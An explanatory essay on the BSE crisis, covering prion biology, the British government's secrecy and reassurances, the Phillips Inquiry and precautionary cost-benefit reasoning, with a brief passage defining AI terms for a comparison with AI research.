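# Managing hazards that are not yet understood: what prion disease and laboratory accidents teach, and how they are compared with AI research

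## Prions, laboratory containment and degrees of ignorance

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle. British government vets recognised it in 1986, and the United Kingdom went on to record about 180,000 cases. People could catch a human form from beef products, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (variant CJD), which is also always fatal. The first evidence that people could catch it came only in the mid-1990s. The public inquiry under Lord Phillips, which reported in 2000, identified the central question as how a government should handle a disease that is known to endanger cattle but might or might not endanger humans.

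Hospitals faced a similar question when they realised that surgical instruments might carry CJD from one patient to another, and laboratories face it whenever their staff handle an agent and may not learn for ten years whether it has infected them. The biology comes first here because much of what made BSE hard to manage follows from what the agent is made of.

### How prions spread

The agent is a prion, a misfolded form of a normal body protein that makes other copies of that protein misfold and can transmit disease. The normal protein, PrP, usually sits on the surface of cells, including nerve cells. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and healthy and diseased PrP can be the same chain folded into different shapes. Stanley Prusiner, the neurologist who coined the word "prion" and won a Nobel Prize for the work in 1997, explains in the National Academies' *Reporting Foodborne Threats*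 that normal PrP consists largely of coils, while the misfolded form has fewer coils and many flat strands.

Misfolding spreads when a misfolded molecule acts as a template for a normal one, which takes on the wrong shape and sticks to it. More molecules join and form a fibre. Manka, Wenborn and colleagues (2023), in *A structural basis for prion strain diversity*, mapped such fibres from infected mice in near-atomic detail and found that each is a stack of single PrP molecules. When a fibre breaks, each piece can keep growing, so every break creates more places where normal protein converts. How one molecule forces the next to refold is still largely unknown, according to *Development of a methodology for large-scale production of prions* (2023).

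In 85 to 90 per cent of human cases, the first misfolding happens spontaneously, for no known reason. Most other patients have inherited a mutation in the PrP gene. Infection from outside explains fewer than one case in a hundred, including variant CJD and cases traced to surgery. Patients still have only palliative care, but Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Couple Aim to Cure Prion Diseases* (2026) describes a trial of a drug that destroys the RNA from which cells make PrP. The trial has been enrolling since the spring of 2026.

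Prion diseases take years to appear but then progress quickly. Cattle with BSE incubate it for about five years on average. *Genome-wide transcriptomics identifies an early preclinical signature of prion infection* notes that people who caught CJD from contaminated growth hormone fell ill more than 20 years after treatment. Once symptoms begin, the common form of CJD typically kills in about four months and variant CJD in about fourteen.

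Part of the delay is the time prions take to multiply. If their quantity doubles every *d* days, a starting dose *N*₀ needs *d* × log₂(*N*/*N*₀) days to reach a quantity *N*, which is a long time when doubling is slow and the dose is tiny. But a dose a thousand times smaller adds only about ten doublings.

Doubling accounts for only part of the delay. In the mouse experiments of *Prion neuropathology follows the accumulation of alternate prion protein isoforms*, infectivity (the amount of agent able to cause infection) rose exponentially and then levelled off. Other abnormal forms of the protein began to build up only after that, at a steady rate that was higher in mice with more normal PrP. The animals fell ill once these forms reached a critical level, which was about the same in every line of mice. A 2024 review, *Strain-Specific Targeting and Destruction of Cells by Prions*, still treats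 the split between a replicating form and a toxic form as a hypothesis. For public health, the order of events matters more than the mechanism, because infectivity in these mice peaked while they still looked well. This is silent infection, in which an animal or person shows no symptoms but may pass the disease on.

In the late 1980s, a vet could suspect BSE from a cow's behaviour and confirm it by examining the brain after death, but had no reliable way to tell a healthy cow from one that was three years into the disease and showed no symptoms. Laboratories usually detect an infection through the body's response to it, such as antibodies, or through the microbe's DNA or RNA. Neither method works for prions, because the body mounts no immune defence against them and they contain no genetic material. Researchers now have seed-amplification tests, which mix a sample with normal PrP and watch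 for misfolding. *Seed amplification and neurodegeneration marker trajectories in individuals at risk* (2023) used these tests to follow people at risk of prion disease.

The species barrier offered some protection. Misfolded PrP from one species is often a poor template for the PrP of another, because the two chains differ in places. Sheep and cattle PrP differ at seven or eight of some 270 positions. A bad fit can lengthen the incubation period or prevent illness altogether. The barrier also depends on the strain of prion, as *Genetic Variation and Strain Dynamics in Chronic Wasting Disease* (2025) explains. Strains appear to be different misfolded shapes of the same chain. The barrier can also shift when a prion passes through a new host. BSE, for example, infects mice but cannot infect hamsters unless it has first passed through mice, as Paul Brown reports in *Mad-Cow Disease in Cattle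 and Human Beings* (American Scientist, 2004).

### What scientists believed in 1986

British officials could compare BSE with three better-known diseases. One was scrapie, the prion disease of sheep, which had been recorded since the early eighteenth century and was widespread in British flocks. There was no evidence that eating infected sheep had ever given anyone CJD. The one serious suspicion came in 1976, when researchers attributed the very high rate of CJD among Libyan Jews to eating lightly cooked sheep brains. Geneticists ruled out that explanation only in 1991, when they found that the patients carried an inherited PrP mutation.

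Kuru was less reassuring, because it showed that people could catch a disease of this family by eating infected tissue, at least from other people. It had spread among the Fore people of New Guinea because mourners ate the brains of dead relatives, and it declined when they gave up the custom. Doctors had known of CJD since the 1920s, and in the 1970s they recognised that medical procedures could transmit it.

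The British government reasoned that if BSE was scrapie in a new host, and scrapie did not harm people, then beef was probably safe. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone's *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000* identifies two gaps in that reasoning. Nobody could be sure that BSE came from scrapie. Even if it did, experiments that Kimberlin and colleagues published in 1987 indicated that nobody could predict which species a strain of scrapie would infect after it had jumped to a new one. From 1990, vets found BSE in domestic cats, which do not catch scrapie. The origin of BSE remains unsettled. The Phillips inquiry judged it implausible that an existing form of scrapie had caused BSE, but Adam's *BSE origins remain obscure, but the epidemic is clearer* reports that within a year a review under Gabriel Horn concluded that nobody could rule it out.

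Scientists also disagreed about what the agent was. In the early 1980s Prusiner had proposed that it consisted of protein alone. This was a radical claim, since every other known infectious agent carries DNA or RNA, and the existence of distinct strains seemed to require genes. Many researchers preferred the idea of a "slow virus" whose genetic material was too small to find, but decades of searching found none. In a 2004 American Scientist article, Brown still hedged on whether the protein acted by itself. Around the same time, Prusiner's group made PrP in bacteria, folded it into fibres in the laboratory and produced disease in mice engineered to make large amounts of PrP. A 2026 review, *TDP‐43 Aggregation*, describes the protein-only account as confirmed. The question was still open in 1986, and a reasonable expert could have told officials to plan for a virus.

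### Degrees of ignorance

"Uncertainty" covers several different conditions, and the BSE story contains a clear instance of each.

Specialists usually reserve the word "risk" for situations where the odds are known. Spontaneous CJD, for example, affects roughly one person in a million each year, so a country of 60 million can expect about 60 cases a year. No one can say who will fall ill, but a health service can plan for the number and notice when it changes.

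Sometimes people can name the possible outcomes but cannot say how likely each one is. Officials at the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food were in this position when they asked, early on, whether BSE could infect humans. In 1988 the head of the ministry's animal health group told colleagues that there was no evidence of human infection but that "we cannot say there is no risk". Van Zwanenberg and Millstone list several further questions that depended on this one: which tissues carried the agent, how much they carried, how the amount changed during incubation, and whether some dose was too small to matter. Any probability attached to the possible answers would have been close to a guess.

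Sometimes nobody whose job is to worry about a hazard has thought of a particular outcome, or of a route to it. Brown's example is mechanically recovered meat. Slaughterhouses stripped a carcass, then compressed what was left, including the backbone, to squeeze out a paste that contained fragments of spinal cord. Manufacturers mixed the paste into sausages, beef patties and stews, usually at 5 to 10 per cent and occasionally at 30. Brown considers this the most likely way people became infected, and says that the scientific community was "completely naive" about the practice. The people who ran the machines knew about it. This kind of ignorance is limited to a particular group, and outsiders can sometimes correct it quickly if someone thinks to ask them.

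Each condition calls for a different response. When the odds are known, a regulator can weigh the cost of a control against the harm it should prevent. When the outcomes are known but the odds are not, experiments help, though experiments on prions take years. When nobody has imagined the outcome, neither method is much use, and regulators are left to consult widely, watch for surprises and prefer controls they can tighten later. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee argues that precaution matters most where the ratio of knowledge to ignorance is low.

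### Precaution and its two errors

A precautionary measure is a control imposed before there is proof of harm, because waiting for proof could allow serious harm. The best-known legal wording, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Gee separates precaution from prevention, which deals with harms already known. On his account, limits on smoking would have been precautionary in the 1950s but could only be preventive by the 1990s.

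The United States took such a measure against scrapie in the mid-1970s, when its Department of Agriculture decided that sheep and goats with the disease, or exposed to it, should not go into human or animal food. The department wanted to protect other flocks and was also concerned about a possible link with CJD. Britain did nothing similar. If BSE began as scrapie, a comparable and fairly cheap rule there might have prevented the epidemic, even though no link between scrapie and CJD has been found.

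A regulator deciding under these conditions can make two kinds of error. It can act on a false alarm (a false positive), imposing burdens to prevent a harm that would not have occurred, or it can miss a real hazard (a false negative). With the same evidence, a lower threshold for action means more false positives and fewer false negatives, and only better evidence reduces both.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner tested critics' claim that precaution causes false alarms by collecting 88 cases that various authors had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false positive only if a regulator had acted and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the suspected risk was absent. Four cases met this standard: saccharin, food irradiation, a maize blight in the American South, and the swine flu that alarmed the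 US government in 1976. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled.

The American response to swine flu led to some deaths, so the harm from a false alarm can go beyond wasted money. The count is good evidence that many famous "scares" were not false alarms, but weaker evidence for the broader claim that false positives are rare. Its definition of a false positive excludes every unresolved case, including those where a regulator may have spent years controlling something harmless. The count also relies on a list of complaints from the literature, which cannot show how often precautionary rules in general prove unnecessary.

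### Laboratory containment and some terms from AI

Laboratories use four biosafety levels, which match practices and equipment to the danger of the agent and of the work. At level 1, staff handle microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and they need little more than an ordinary bench, a coat and a sink. Level 2 is for agents of moderate danger, such as salmonella. The laboratory restricts entry, and staff use a ventilated cabinet for work likely to cause splashes or sprays. Level 3 covers agents that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, so the ventilation draws air inwards and staff work with open containers only in cabinets. Level 4 is for agents such as Ebola virus, and staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves fixed into a closed cabinet.

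Prions fit this scale awkwardly. The standard American manual allows most prion work at level 2 and advises level 3 in some circumstances, although an untreatable and always fatal disease would seem to call for level 4. The main known danger is a cut or needle-stick, whereas sealed suits mainly protect against airborne agents. Choosing a level therefore depends on knowing how an agent infects people, which may not be known when the agent is new.

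People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) cite BSE and laboratory accidents because they believe that AI developers, too, must choose controls for a hazard before anyone understands how it arises, how it spreads or how long it can stay hidden. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training, an automatic process that adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the program's outputs score well on examples or tasks. An AI agent, as distinct from an infectious agent, is a model that can take actions over many steps, such as running code or sending email, as well as answer questions. Safety training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend and refuse harmful requests. A model is misaligned if its behaviour, or whatever goals drive it, departs from what its developers intended.

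## Reporting a new disease and saying what is not known

Nobody can control a new hazard until someone reports it. Officials who learn of a new disease have to tell the people who can act on it, such as vets, doctors and other departments, as well as the public, who must decide what to eat in the meantime. The British government told its own senior doctor about BSE more than a year late, and it claimed to know more than it did when it spoke to the public.

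### The secrecy of 1986 to 1988

Scientists at the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food's Central Veterinary Laboratory recognised BSE in November 1986. One of them later recalled that by December they were under strict confidentiality about discussing it with outsiders. During the first half of 1987 the ministry restricted news of the disease even inside the State Veterinary Service, whose vets were well placed to spot new cases.

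Van Zwanenberg and Millstone, whose history of the affair draws on public inquiry documents, trace the motive to the Chief Veterinary Officer's first briefing of his minister. He warned that the disease could seriously affect exports and advised against any restrictions. He thought ill-informed publicity might lead to "hysterical demands for immediate, draconian Government measures" and prompt other countries to refuse British cattle.

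The ministry also declined at first to make BSE notifiable, which would have required farmers and vets to report every suspected case. One official objected that this "might imply to the general public we know something they don't". Notification costs very little and shows a government the size of an outbreak, so by trying to keep the public calm, the ministry also left itself less well informed. It recorded about 1,200 sick cattle in 1987 and the first half of 1988, and the true number was almost certainly higher. Most of those animals went into human food. BSE became notifiable only in June 1988.

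By February 1988 the press was taking an interest and case numbers were climbing. Senior officials changed their minds and proposed that the government slaughter visibly sick cattle and compensate the farmers. They argued privately that the government would otherwise be blamed if BSE turned out to infect people. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone put the cost of compensation for the cases recorded up to mid-1988 at about £1.5 million. Slaughtering almost the entire national herd, the only way to be sure of eradicating the disease, might have cost £12–15 billion.

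The minister, John MacGregor, refused the cheap option. His private secretary explained that MacGregor could not see where the offsetting savings would come from and expected the policy to damage exports. MacGregor was also worried about sugar beet growers. They had been asking for compensation on the same grounds, that it would help stop a disease spreading, and the ministry had publicly turned them down.

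The Chief Medical Officer, the government's most senior doctor, first heard of BSE in March 1988, sixteen months after the laboratory had recognised it. Agriculture officials had advised their ministers that they needed his support to leave sick cattle in the food supply. He insisted on a committee of outside experts. At its first meeting, on 20 June 1988, the committee, chaired by Sir Richard Southwood, said that sick cattle must stop going into food.

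So within about three months of a doctor's arrival, the government had been advised to adopt a measure that MacGregor had rejected, and it could not easily ignore that advice. The doctors deserve only part of the credit, since the ministry's own officials had proposed the same measure in February. But the Chief Medical Officer had enough standing to make the government address the question, and the ministry could have asked him a year earlier.

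How long the secrecy lasted depends on what counts as secrecy. Lord Phillips said, in remarks reported by The Independent, that the cover-up ended six months after the discovery and that officials concealed nothing afterwards. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone find that most researchers, most doctors and the senior people in other departments knew nothing until early 1988. Both accounts can be right, because officials can lift an order to keep quiet without informing anybody. A neurologist who might one day see a strange case of dementia was hardly better prepared in the autumn of 1987 than in the spring.

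### A ministry with two duties

Successive governments had given the agriculture ministry the job of promoting the economic interests of farmers and the food industry, but it was also responsible for protecting consumers from hazards in food. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone regard this dual role as the underlying problem. Even a measure that costs nothing to carry out can conflict with such a ministry's economic aims, because any measure that mentions human health may reduce beef sales.

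The conflict affected who gave advice. The Public Health Laboratory Service, which normally tracked new infections in people, had no part in BSE policy. The Chief Medical Officer for Wales recalled that officials opposed involving it because that would have looked like admitting a possible risk to humans. A ministry official told the inquiry that the key to an outside committee was who sat on it.

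It also limited what anyone found out. A random survey of the brains of slaughtered cattle would have helped to estimate how many infected but symptomless animals people were eating. The laboratories had the capacity and the cost would have been fairly low, but the ministry ran no such survey until 1999, and then only on cattle already barred from human food. The government's whole position rested on comparing BSE with scrapie, yet an experiment to test whether cattle fed scrapie-infected material would develop BSE did not start until 1996. Some of the uncertainty about BSE was unavoidable because prion diseases develop so slowly, but the ministry had chosen to accept much of it.

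The public inquiry concluded that the ministry did not favour farmers at consumers' expense as a matter of policy. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone find this hard to reconcile with the inquiry's own evidence. The documents they quote give them some support, since exports and public spending appear repeatedly as reasons for doing nothing. But they admit that their account is selective, and a few dozen quotations from a vast archive could give a misleading impression of what occupied officials from day to day.

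The conflict could affect the ministry's decisions even without a policy of favouring farmers. A warning would have cost farmers money within days. Nobody knew whether it would protect anyone, and any people it might have protected would not have fallen ill for years. An official who tried to weigh both harms fairly would still have felt the farmers' losses more.

A European research project found that countries where one institution both promoted the industry and protected consumers, such as Ireland, generally took fewer precautions against BSE than countries that separated those roles, such as Austria. This is some evidence that the structure was to blame. But Ireland also depended far more on beef exports than Austria, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from how each government was organised.

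Britain divided the work in 2000, when it set up the Food Standards Agency with consumer protection as its main objective. According to Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament, the agriculture minister Nick Brown told MPs that the agency held its board meetings in public and published its advice to ministers. He also promised to publish the scientific advice behind his own decisions. The new Freedom of Information Act did not go as far as some MPs wanted. The government had resisted their attempt to include a right to see the factual advice that ministers receive.

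### What the advisers wrote and what ministers said

In May 1990 the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), the scientists advising the government on BSE, warned policy-makers that too little was known to rule out a risk to people "categorically". The committee added that it was not appropriate to insist on zero risk, and it did not say that beef was dangerous. A minister could have quoted all of its advice without causing a panic.

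That month John Gummer, who had succeeded MacGregor as agriculture minister, ate a hamburger in front of television cameras and offered one to his four-year-old daughter. On 7 June he told the House of Commons that British beef was "perfectly safe" and that he had "clear scientific evidence" for this.

The statement in the Commons was more serious than the hamburger, though people remember the hamburger. A father who offers his child a hamburger presumably believes it is safe, and he may be sincerely mistaken. But by citing clear scientific evidence, the minister told Parliament that scientists had established this, when the government's own committee had just advised that they had not.

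Also in 1990, SEAC drafted a paper on the safety of beef for the Chief Medical Officer. SEAC acknowledged in the draft that some edible offal still on sale had, on rare occasions, shown low levels of infectivity, and that no scientist could then guarantee absolutely that British or Irish beef was safe. The draft went to the health and agriculture departments for comment, and both passages were among the cuts that followed. The agriculture official who sent the revised paper to ministers told them that "the most potentially inflammatory pieces of drafting" were gone.

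Departments routinely comment on scientific drafts, and some drafts need it. The harm came from presenting the edited version as the scientists' own view. The scientists had also sometimes left things out before the departments saw their advice. In 1988, Southwood's committee did not recommend keeping the brains of all cattle out of food because, he later explained, they thought it a "no-goer" with a ministry that already found their proposals revolutionary. A political judgement could therefore shape the committee's advice, and departments could then remove the caveats and present the result to the public as science.

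Brown told MPs in 2001 that the inquiry had found that the advisers, too, did not always get full information about how well the controls were working. Some of their advice was therefore based on an incomplete account of facts that the government already had.

By then the reassurances were also getting in the way of the controls. Once a minister has called beef perfectly safe, people may ask why each new restriction is necessary and what else might be wrong. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone describe a ministry meeting in September 1989, two months before a ban on certain cattle offal took effect. Officials discussed mechanically recovered meat, a paste that could contain fragments of spinal cord. They recognised the possible danger but agreed not to raise it, because doing so might force them to concede that other tissues outside the planned ban were dangerous too.

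The following February the Institute of Environmental Health Officers, whose members enforced the rules in slaughterhouses, asked that staff remove the meat from the head before splitting the skull to take out the brain. Staff were doing it in the opposite order, which contaminated the meat. The change would have cost little. Ministers had qualms about the existing practice, but a senior official warned that new rules would fuel debate and lead to demands about spinal cords. After that, he thought, people would start asking about nerves and lymph nodes, which nobody could remove from a carcass. The ministry made no new rule.

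Slaughterhouse inspectors heard the same reassurances as the public. A representative of the enforcement staff said in 1996 that they had been getting the message that "there probably wasn't a problem anyway" and that the offal rules might be window dressing. By not telling the public about a possible risk, the government also kept that information from the people whose work was supposed to reduce it.

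The policy collapsed on 20 March 1996, when the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that doctors had identified a new form of CJD and that BSE was its most likely cause. There was no contingency plan for that announcement. Many of the people who might have written one had hoped and believed, as Brown put it, that nobody would ever find a link.

### The Phillips Inquiry

The Labour government elected in 1997 announced a public inquiry that December. The inquiry's task was to review the history of BSE and variant CJD up to 20 March 1996 and to judge the official response given what people knew at the time (BSE Inquiry, 2000). Lord Phillips, a senior judge, chaired it, and the other members were June Bridgeman and Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a Cambridge pathologist.

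The three took written and oral evidence from more than 600 witnesses and published statements and transcripts online and in print. The London Review of Books reported that the inquiry cost £27 million, filled 16 volumes weighing 25 kilograms, and took more than twice as long as the one year originally planned. Britain therefore has an unusually complete public record of how a government handled a hazard it did not understand, including the documents that critics now quote to dispute the inquiry's conclusions.

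Brown read the inquiry's main conclusions to the Commons on 26 October 2000, the day the report was published (Hansard, *BSE Inquiry Report*, 2000). The inquiry found that most of those responsible for the response "emerge with credit", and that the government took sensible measures but was sometimes late and did not always enforce them properly. The government did not lie to the public, the inquiry concluded. It believed the risk to humans was remote, so it concentrated on preventing an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry called this campaign of reassurance a mistake, and elsewhere in the report it described the government's approach to public information as one "whose object was sedation". When the truth came out in March 1996, the public felt betrayed and stopped trusting what the government said about risk.

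The inquiry criticised nearly 30 senior civil servants and eight former ministers, according to Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*, which also reported a widespread view that the scientists had got off lightly. But the inquiry warned readers against looking for villains or scapegoats, and The Lancet's *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* interpreted it as blaming departments, committees and systems of communication. John Major, prime minister in March 1996, pointed out in the Commons that many of those criticised had also done most to tackle BSE. His warning applies to inquiries in general, since the more decisions someone makes, the more an inquiry can find to criticise.

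The inquiry was especially lenient about reassurance. It concluded that the lessons depended on hindsight and that nobody deserved criticism for following the general approach.

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone disagree most sharply with the inquiry about what policy-makers believed. They argue that policy-makers repeatedly claimed certainty when they knew from their advisers that there was none. The inquiry held, as The Independent also reported, that the vast majority of those involved "believed, subjectively", that BSE was no threat to human health.

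The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different beliefs. A minister can sincerely think that beef is safe and still know that science has not shown it. If lying means saying what one believes to be false, the inquiry may well be right that nobody lied about beef. Gummer's claim to have clear scientific evidence is harder to excuse. SEAC gave its advice in May 1990, the month before he spoke, so he overstated the evidence even by what was known at the time. The dates don't show how closely he had read the committee's advice. Brown drew a similar lesson in 2001, when he told MPs that ministers had been wrong to go beyond what their officials had advised.

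The inquiry's own lessons may not have reached the people who needed them. In 2001, according to Just Food, Ferguson-Smith complained that the task force handling an epidemic of foot and mouth disease had overlooked the report. He feared that it would become a very expensive doorstop because it was too long to read.

### The case for reassurance

The officials had a better argument than the word "sedation" suggests. They thought the risk was remote, and scrapie gave them some reason to think so. They also expected people to react to a remote risk as if it were a large one. A shopper who hears that the government cannot rule out a fatal brain disease from beef loses little by buying chicken instead. If millions of shoppers do the same, farms and abattoirs go out of business over a hazard that probably does not exist, and they will not reopen if it is later ruled out.

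Nobody had a figure that the officials could have offered to keep the fear in proportion, and they could not have promised zero risk without slaughtering the herd. On this view, the officials used "safe" as people do when they call a car safe, and a minister who used the word gave listeners a truer picture of a remote risk than one who listed everything scientists had not yet ruled out.

Events in 1996 partly support this, since people did stop buying beef. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone cite estimates that the export ban ended a trade worth £700 million a year, and that the total market for British beef shrank by 36 per cent in real terms over the following twelve months. But those losses followed news of probable human deaths after years of official denials, so they are a poor guide to what a candid statement would have cost in 1990. Still, reassurance had not prevented the reaction that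 officials feared.

The argument also does not justify ministers' claims that safety had been proved. It might justify a calm tone, and it might justify telling people that the risk was probably very small, which was a defensible view in 1990 and compatible with SEAC's advice. Some of the reactions that officials feared would also have been reasonable. The Chief Veterinary Officer's first briefing put lost exports and public hysteria in the same sentence, but a foreign government that refused British cattle while nobody knew how BSE spread would have been taking an ordinary precaution.

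The hardest point to defend is that the reassurances made the hazard worse when the danger from BSE turned out to be real. They discouraged controls on recovered meat and head meat, which increased the amount of infected tissue that people might eat. An official might reasonably accept a small chance of a great loss of trust for a large chance of sparing farmers a needless panic, but the officials' argument leaves out this added danger.

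### Writing down what is not known

"There is no evidence that people can catch BSE" was a true statement in 1990, and a misleading one. The value of such a statement depends on whether evidence would have appeared by then if the hazard were real. By Bayes' rule, a new observation changes the odds on a hypothesis like this:

odds after = odds before × P(no human cases by 1990, if BSE infects people) ÷ P(no human cases by 1990, if it does not)

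Human prion infections can take decades to cause symptoms, and BSE had been spreading widely for only a few years. Doctors would therefore have expected to see no human cases in 1990 whether or not BSE could infect people, so the absence of cases was very little evidence that it couldn't. Most of the grounds for optimism came from the comparison with scrapie, and an honest statement had to include both that comparison and its weaknesses.

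The government could have published something like the following in June 1990, using only what its advisers and officials already knew:

> BSE is a fatal disease of cattle. We do not know whether people can catch it. We think the risk is small, mainly because scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, has been common for over two hundred years and we have no evidence that it harms people. But BSE may not behave like scrapie, and a cat has recently developed a disease of the same kind. We have found no human cases, but we cannot yet conclude much from that because these diseases can take ten years or more to appear. We have banned from human food the cattle tissues that we think carry the most infection. Some infected cattle look healthy and we have no test for them, so small amounts of infection may still reach your food. Our scientific advisers cannot promise that there is no risk. Ministers have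 decided that the remaining risk does not justify a ban on beef. You can reduce your own risk by avoiding products made with mechanically recovered meat, which include some sausages, burgers and pies. Doctors are watching for unusual cases of CJD, and we will publish what they find every six months. If they find a case that looks connected with BSE, we will tell you at once and review these rules.

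The statement says that the risk is judged to be small, why, and what fact might undermine that judgement. A reader who later heard about more sick cats would have known why they mattered. The statement also says which parts of the problem the controls do not cover, so a ban on recovered meat a year later would have looked like the next step in a policy, without anyone having to retract a promise.

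The sentence about ministers is there because no experiment could settle whether to allow the sale of beef. That decision depended on how much risk people should accept and who should pay to reduce it. Attributing the decision to ministers would have made them accountable for it and kept the scientists from appearing to have made it.

The advice about sausages and burgers would have been the hardest part to get the ministry to approve, because it would have cost particular companies money. It is also the only part people can act on, since without it a worried family could only give up beef altogether or trust the minister.

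Some newspapers would have printed the second sentence in large type and ignored the rest, and sales would probably have fallen, which no wording could have prevented. But the approach is workable, because SEAC later adopted much of it. When the committee advised on beef sold on the bone, after the crisis of 1996, it set out the possible consequences of each option and identified which decisions ministers would have to take.

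## Choosing the first controls and checking that they work

By the end of 1989 Britain had three controls on BSE. Farmers could no longer give feed made from cattle or sheep to their cattle, the government was slaughtering visibly sick animals and compensating their owners, and slaughterhouses had to keep certain offal out of human food. These controls prevented a great deal of infection, but much still got through. Ministers had left some gaps on purpose because closing them would have been expensive. Others opened in feed mills and slaughterhouses and lasted for years.

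### The options and what they cost

The surest way to get rid of BSE was to slaughter every animal that might have eaten contaminated feed. Nobody could tell which batches carried the agent. Almost every dairy herd had eaten meat and bone meal, a protein supplement that rendering plants made from carcasses and slaughterhouse waste, and farmers bred most beef cattle from dairy herds. The policy would therefore have meant killing nearly all of Britain's 12 million or so cattle. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimated its cost using the £865 per animal that the government paid farmers in 1996. Payments at that rate would have come to about £10.4 billion, and slaughter, incineration and lost jobs would have raised the total to between £12 billion and £15 billion.

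The cheapest way to protect consumers was to take visibly sick cattle out of the food supply. Vets recorded about 1,200 of them in 1987 and the first half of 1988. Compensation would have cost at most £1,000 an animal, or £1.2 million in total, and van Zwanenberg and Millstone allow for £1.5 million. The government could have gone further without spending much public money, by banning either meat from any herd with a case of BSE or the tissues most likely to carry the agent, whichever animal they came from.

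An official could have compared these prices with a short calculation. If the only benefit that counts is preventing human deaths, a control is worth its price when

*p* × *N* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that BSE can infect people, *N* is the number of deaths the control would prevent if it can, *V* is what the government will spend to prevent one death, and *C* is the cost of the control. Suppose *V* is £1 million, a round figure chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and suppose a death in twenty years' time matters as much as one tomorrow. Each option then has to prevent at least this many deaths, if BSE can infect people, to justify its cost:

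| Chance that BSE can infect people | Removing visibly sick cattle (£1.5 million) | Slaughtering almost the whole herd (£12–15 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3 | 24,000–30,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 15 | 120,000–150,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 150 | 1.2–1.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,500 | 12–15 million |

Halving *V* doubles every number of deaths in the table.

Officials thought human infection unlikely, and a fair guess is that they put the chance at one in a hundred. At those odds, leaving sick cattle in food made sense only if, should the disease infect people, fewer than 150 would die from eating these 1,200 animals, or about one for every eight carcasses. That toll would be high, but a single carcass could reach many people, especially once manufacturers had mixed its scraps into sausages and pies, and nobody knew how much of the agent it carried or how little was enough to infect someone. At one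 in a thousand, each carcass would have had to kill more than one person to justify removing the cattle, and a sceptical minister could reasonably have doubted that. So the low price alone did not settle whether to remove them.

The calculation leaves out benefits that make the case much stronger. Sick carcasses were also going into animal feed, and the epidemic was growing, which means that each infected animal was on average passing the disease to more than one other. Until the feed ban, removing a sick cow would have paid for itself if it saved one or two others from the disease, even if BSE never harmed people. Protecting healthy cattle would have provided a large part of the offsetting savings that MacGregor had asked about.

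Slaughtering the herd is much harder to justify. At a chance of one in a hundred, it would have had to prevent more than a million deaths in a country of 60 million. That count should include only the deaths that cheaper controls would miss. If those controls prevented nine deaths in ten, the total toll without any controls would have to be ten times the figures in the table to justify the slaughter.

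In 1998 the agriculture departments expected to spend £4.2 billion on the BSE crisis between 1996 and 2001, and the collapse of the beef market cost the economy an estimated £1.15 billion in its first year. Together these were less than half the cost of slaughter, and an official in 1988 would have had to discount them for the chance that the crisis would never happen.

Slaughter might not have kept Britain free of BSE for ever, either. Prusiner argues in the National Academies volume that prions can arise spontaneously in any mammal, and suggests that cattle may develop them at the same rate as humans, one to five cases per million a year. At that rate, a restocked herd of 12 million would produce 12 to 60 new cases a year. Few would spread as long as nobody fed those animals to other cattle.

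The probabilities in the table and any estimate of how many people would have died are guesses. But the expensive option cost 8,000 to 10,000 times as much as the cheap one, whatever value the government puts on a life. Officials could therefore see which measures to try first without a good estimate of the human risk. They did need one to decide how much further to go, and for that they relied on what was known about scrapie.

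### BSE as scrapie in cattle

An argument by analogy compared BSE in cattle with scrapie in sheep. People had eaten sheep from scrapie-infected flocks for more than two centuries with no sign of harm. If BSE was scrapie that had spread to cattle, people could presumably eat infected cattle safely too.

Considerable evidence supported the claim that BSE came from scrapie in sheep. The damage in the cows' brains closely resembled scrapie, and the feed that carried BSE contained the remains of sheep. Paul Brown gives more evidence in American Scientist. Britain had many sheep relative to cattle, and scrapie was widespread among them. The early BSE cases also seemed to start in several places at once. Infected sheep could easily have entered several rendering plants, whereas spontaneous cases in cattle would have had to arise in all those places at nearly the same time. Other countries, including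 the United States, changed their rendering methods at about the same time as Britain but had no epidemic, which also counts against a spontaneous origin in cattle.

Brown thought that, on balance, BSE had probably come from sheep, though he acknowledged that some facts fit this explanation badly. Scrapie, the sheep disease, has many strains, while BSE seems to have only one. He was writing in 2004, when he knew that BSE had killed people.

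An expert could therefore accept that BSE came from scrapie and still reject the conclusion that beef was safe to eat. That conclusion also depended on the assumption that scrapie would stay harmless to people after it had adapted to cattle. The 1987 experiments on scrapie strains that jump species had already given reason to doubt this. The theory itself gave another, because if BSE was scrapie, then scrapie had just started an epidemic in cattle, which had lived alongside infected sheep for centuries. In early 1988, the head of the ministry's animal health group told colleagues that they had to face the possibility that the disease "could cross another species gap".

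In May 1988, government advisers attended a meeting at the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control, a public laboratory that tests medicines such as vaccines. The minutes record the conclusion that "by analogy (with scrapie and CJD) BSE may be transmissible to humans". Van Zwanenberg and Millstone know of no earlier official document that treated the chance of human infection as possibly more than remote. Like the ministry, the people at the meeting reasoned by analogy, but they reached a more worrying conclusion because they compared BSE with CJD, a human disease, as well as with scrapie, a sheep disease. Scrapie was the closer match because it was common in farm animals that people regularly ate. But nobody had a rule for deciding which comparison should count for more, and the ministry chose the one that allowed it to say beef was safe.

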